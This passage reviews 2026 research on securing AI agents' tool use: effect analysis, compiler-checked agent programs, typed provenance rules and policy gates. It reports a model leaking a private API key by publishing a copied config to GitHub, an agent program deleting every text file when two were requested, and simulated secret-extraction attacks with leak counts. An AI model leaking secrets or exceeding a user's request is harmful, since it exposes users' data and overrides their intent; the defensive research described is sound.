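The checks so far rely on someone describing each tool correctly. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets part of the description from the tool's code. Its static analysis lists the tool's *effects*, the ways it reads or changes anything outside itself. For a tool that is supposed to save text to a file, the list might show that the text can reach the disk and that information about the text can also reach the network, perhaps because the developer added usage statistics without mentioning them.

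A list like this is too coarse for many decisions. It can show that a tool writes files, but the file's path often isn't known until the model makes the call. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or web address against a policy for that call. The static analysis then confirms that every effect is wrapped.

In Adam and colleagues' main example of a bad combination, a user asks an assistant to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a private API key, publishing the project makes the key public. Both requests are ordinary, and both tools work correctly. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 make this mistake.

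In replays of recorded sessions of this scenario, a conventional sandbox around the whole server, with one fixed policy, let the assistant publish the file whether or not it contained a key. The new approach allowed the harmless version and stopped the leak. It could stop the leak either by cutting off the network or by hiding the configuration file. With the file hidden, the assistant could still publish the rest of the project to GitHub.

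The test covered three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The test also relied on something else to supply the right policy for each call, including whether the file contained a secret, and supplying that policy is a large part of the problem. The method seems able to enforce a good policy precisely if someone or something can write one.

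In the weak-key case, even a perfect list of effects would be empty, because `derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` each just take some values and return another. Adam and colleagues mention a planning tool that also affects nothing outside itself, which their system would allow under any policy. An analysis that already reads the code could in principle also report that the output of `derive_key` depends on only the first 16 bytes of the password, but the published method describes only effects, not calculations.

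### When the model writes its calls as a program

If the model writes a program instead of making separate calls, the insecure combination appears in the code:

```
key = derive_key(password)
result = encrypt_cbc(file, key)
```

These two lines are the missing caller, like `handle_request` in the example from Cho and colleagues, so a misuse detector can trace the key. If the model shortened the password itself, that would appear in the program too, in a line such as `key = password[:16]`.

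*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that the model write the whole workflow as a program in a restricted format, and that nothing run until existing tools, such as CodeQL, have checked and approved it. One rule in the article is that the contents of fetched emails must not reach the body of a message to an outside address. A checker can look for any path in the program that would break this rule, as it would look for a flaw in code written by a person.

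Meijer also shows how a check can approve a bad program. A user asks the model to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and it writes a program that deletes every text file. If the only requirement is that the two files be gone afterwards, the program passes. To catch the error, the check must also require that all other files remain. Encryption has the same problem, because both routes meet a requirement that the file end up encrypted.

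A program is most useful to a checker if it leaves few decisions until it runs. The web agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) writes its program before it reads any content from the website. Only 13 of 627 such programs called a language model, for jobs such as classifying a review, and that model had no access to tools. In the other 614, ordinary code determined everything that happened after the program started.

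Models don't seem to do much worse when they write programs instead of making ordinary tool calls. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which parts of a program may use files or the network. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a software-repair benchmark, the one model tested scored slightly lower, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

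Rejecting a whole program also avoids half-finished work. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 but has an error in its last line. The compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100, and the model receives the error message and tries again. On a web-research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that the model wrote. That is a manageable number of retries, though it includes code that failed to compile for any reason, not only unsafe code.

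But a compiler enforces only the rules it has. The system from Odersky and colleagues wraps secret data in a container called `Classified`. A program may transform the data inside, but only with functions that can't write files, use the network or affect anything else. Two models each faced 131 attempts to extract secrets, and neither leaked anything when the data was in the container. Without the container, one model leaked in 2 trials and the other in 11.

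Suppose the secret is a password and the program cuts it to 16 bytes. The function that does this affects nothing outside itself, so the compiler allows it, and the shortened password stays in its container. The system keeps the password from leaking, but shortening it can make it easier for an attacker to guess. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to ensure correct results.

### A rule about what produced the value

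One of these papers, *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), contains the kind of rule that the password example needs. It describes an assistant that compiles reading lists and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, so that it doesn't invent any.

A type called `Trusted Bib` ensures that every entry added to the reading list comes from DBLP. Only one function can create a value of this type, and it fetches the entry from DBLP. The function that adds entries to the reading list accepts only this type. The model can sort and filter entries freely, but an entry it writes itself is ordinary text, so a program that tries to add it fails to compile. The check depends only on which function produced the entry, not on what the entry contains.

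The same design would work for keys. A developer could define a type called `PasswordKey` that only `secure_derive_key` can create, and an encryption function that accepts only that type. The program with `derive_key`, or one in which the model itself cut the password, would then fail to compile before any tool ran. If HKDF accepted only a second type, for random secrets, the model could not pass it a password.

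This resembles Tink's key objects and the key references that a server can issue, but the application does the checking. A developer could therefore apply one rule to tools from several vendors, as long as the model can reach those tools only through the typed functions. Like those designs, it wouldn't help with an easily guessed password.

Zhou and colleagues report benchmark results for a different rule, which limits what a program may do after it reads untrusted data. With the rule on, their system resisted all 735 simulated attacks on each of four models, but it completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 with the rule off. A rule about keys would probably reduce task completion much less, because it would affect only programs that encrypt something, but nobody has measured this.

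Applications that make ordinary tool calls could check a key's origin too. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into a gate that checks each proposed call using facts from real tool results and the user's messages, not the model's own claims. Such a gate could record the keys that `secure_derive_key` returns and block calls that pass any other key to `encrypt_cbc`. It would have to recognise a key after the model had changed its format, for instance from hexadecimal to base64. The *NOMOS* gate decides in microseconds. By contrast, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average with a rebuilt version of an earlier system that asks a language model to approve each important call. *AGATE* (2026) also records where data came from and uses this when deciding whether to allow a call.

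Some systems let an operator write rules about combinations of tools. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses a logic language in which a rule can forbid a call when several facts about the tools and the task are all true. The system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly with the full set of rules, but did much worse without the rules about combinations. Those rules mainly cover cases such as reading private data and then using the network. The language could also express a rule that forbids encryption if the key came from a tool that isn't a suitable key derivation function.

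Establishing which tools are suitable is harder. Ravindran and Deochake collect facts from a tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in trial runs and its source code. `derive_key` opens no files or connections that would reveal its weakness, so someone would have to read its code or test it. An operator who relied on the name would list it as a key derivation function, and the rule would then approve the weak key.
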